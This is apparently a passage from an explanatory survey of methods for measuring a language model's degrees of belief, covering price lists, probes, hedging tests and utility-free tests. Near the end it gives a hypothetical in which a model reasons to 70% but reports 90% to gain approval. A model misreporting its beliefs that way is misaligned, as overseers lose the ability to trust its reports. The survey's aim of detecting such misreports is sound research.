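The remaining assumptions about how the agent chooses are easier to test on models. A researcher can include choices with an obvious answer to check that the model prefers a higher chance of the prize, and can give it the probability to check that it applies the payment rule correctly. GPT-5.5 passed one test of this second kind with reasoning but not without it. The agent doesn't need to be risk neutral if there is a single fixed prize.

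Putting each task in a separate context window stops a model from combining its tasks into one large gamble, but makes it less certain that the same agent answers every task. A student who fills in ten rows of a price list is one person throughout, whereas a model that sees each row in a separate window may reason differently each time, even though the same network produces every answer.

Smolin and Wilder say a belief could belong to the network itself, to one instance of it with a particular text in its context window, or to a character the network plays. They suggest comparing these candidates' answers instead of deciding in advance which one holds the belief. A model's answers varied with the reasoning that preceded them, so they conclude that attributing beliefs to instances, separately from the underlying model, is sometimes useful.

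When a model's instances hold different beliefs, a price list may not identify a single matching probability. Suppose half the instances conclude that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning and the other half conclude 90%. If each instance chooses consistently, half will take the lottery over a bet on the candidate at every known chance between 60% and 90%, so the choice rate stays at 50% across that range. The average belief is 75%, but no instance holds it. If all the instances held a belief near 75% and chose with some noise, the choice rate would instead rise gradually around 75%.

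Researchers can measure one instance's belief by copying its context window after it has finished reasoning, then putting each row in a separate copy. If they want to know what the model tends to conclude, they should instead sample many fresh context windows and report the spread as well as the average.

Herrmann and Levinstein also consider whether beliefs must be stable over time. People's beliefs usually persist from day to day and change for understandable reasons. A model's beliefs can change when a developer retrains it or when new information enters the conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs must be, noting that philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one time.

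### Whether the belief has to exist first

Herrmann and Levinstein think that researchers should look for beliefs inside the network. They propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly correct about settled facts that the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it roughly follows the rules of logic and probability, and it doesn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
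- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing answers, so altering it changes what the model writes.

They include several criteria because one alone can be misleading. Researchers often look for beliefs with a *probe*, a small separate program that reads a network's internal activity. One set of probes distinguished true from false sentences with high accuracy. But when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were evidently detecting something that matched truth only in the original sentences. Even a probe that passed this test might instead be detecting whether a claim is easy to verify online.

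According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), *interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that an agent has beliefs and desires if its behavior makes sense as that of a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. They don't require an internal representation. The paper gives the example of a language agent instructed to plan a Valentine's Day party. It then behaved in complex ways that would be very hard to explain without mentioning that goal.

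Smolin and Wilder's results support this approach for capable models. They fitted the relationship between belief and choice in two of their three areas, such as medicine and Werewolf, and used it to predict decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions were still highly accurate when the third area also used wording that was not in the fitted data. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from a model's behavior alone, partly because models then did little besides produce short texts. These results weaken that argument, although they cover only three areas and yes-or-no events.

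Predicting behavior well still may not be what it means to have a belief. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 against defining degrees of belief by bets, as de Finetti did, or by preferences more generally, and proposed treating degree of belief as a basic concept instead. On their view, an agent could think rain is likely without caring about any prize. A betting test would find no belief in such an agent, and some language models might be like this.

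Offering a bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* treats this problem as fundamental. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely a model thinks it is that the current conversation is an experiment. A list of ten bets on the question would be strong evidence that the conversation is an experiment, so the model's choices wouldn't reveal what it thought beforehand.

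Whether the belief must exist before the question therefore depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher who wants to predict a model's decisions needs only a number that predicts them well, even if the model works out that number during the experiment. Explaining an earlier action requires a belief that already existed when the model acted. To detect a false report, the researcher needs a belief that formed before the report, even if it formed after the question. For example, a model misreports its belief if it reasons its way to 70% after being asked and then reports 90% to gain approval.

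### Doing without a known utility

Several methods are designed to measure beliefs without assuming that the prize has the same value whatever happens. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, designed a procedure for people who, like the first farmer, value the same prize differently depending on what happens. Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, give two methods for handling outside stakes that the experimenter can't see. The first works out the stakes from a person's choices before eliciting the probability. The second, like Karni's procedure, assumes that utility has a limit, and its estimate gets closer to the true belief as the payments grow.

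Paying people enough for this to work would be extremely expensive, so experimenters would probably have to use imaginary payments. They could do the same with a language model, but they would again have to assume that the model believes in the payments and wants them.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* takes a cheaper approach, which adds one question to an ordinary elicitation. The experimenter needs an action that makes the event more likely, though it isn't necessary to know by how much. For the farmers, this could be seeding the clouds. After reporting a probability of rain, each farmer chooses between two coin tosses:

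- In the *risky option*, heads brings both the prize and the cloud seeding, and tails brings neither.
- In the *hedging option*, heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only the cloud seeding.

Both options have the same chance of seeding and the same chance of the prize, and differ only in whether a farmer who wins the prize also gets the seeding. Suppose seeding would raise the first farmer's belief in rain from 80% to 90%. The prize is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 with seeding and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 without it, so the first farmer prefers the hedging option. The second farmer values the prize at 1.2 in both cases and is indifferent.

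The extra question distinguishes two farmers who made identical bets. In general, choosing the hedging option means the reported probability was too low, and choosing the risky option means it was too high. The test shows only the direction of the error, so the experimenter knows that the first farmer's belief is above 67% but not that it is 80%.

A researcher could try this with a model that needs a file to finish its work and has reported how likely the file is to exist. The influential action could be running a recovery program, and the prize could be extra searches. The model would still have to believe the researcher will do as promised, and answer both questions from the same belief. The method also needs an action the researcher can take, which rules out questions about the past and most questions about distant events.

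The utility-free tests by Yamin and colleagues need neither a prize nor an influential action, but they can't detect a distortion that leaves the order of the reports unchanged. They also assume that utility depends on the action and the outcome but not on the details of the case. Without this assumption, any pattern of decisions would fit some set of preferences. For example, a model might treat a patient because it believes the patient is ill, or because it prefers to treat people with that patient's symptoms, and no test of its choices could distinguish the two explanations. Yamin and colleagues choose to count whatever predicts the illness as part of the belief.

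Smolin and Wilder also avoid assuming a utility, by estimating from the data how high a belief must be before the model acts. But they still have to fix the scale of the hidden belief, and they do this with the model's stated probabilities, which they assume are correct on average for each level of belief. If a model shaded all its reports toward 50%, the estimated beliefs could be shaded too and still predict its decisions well.
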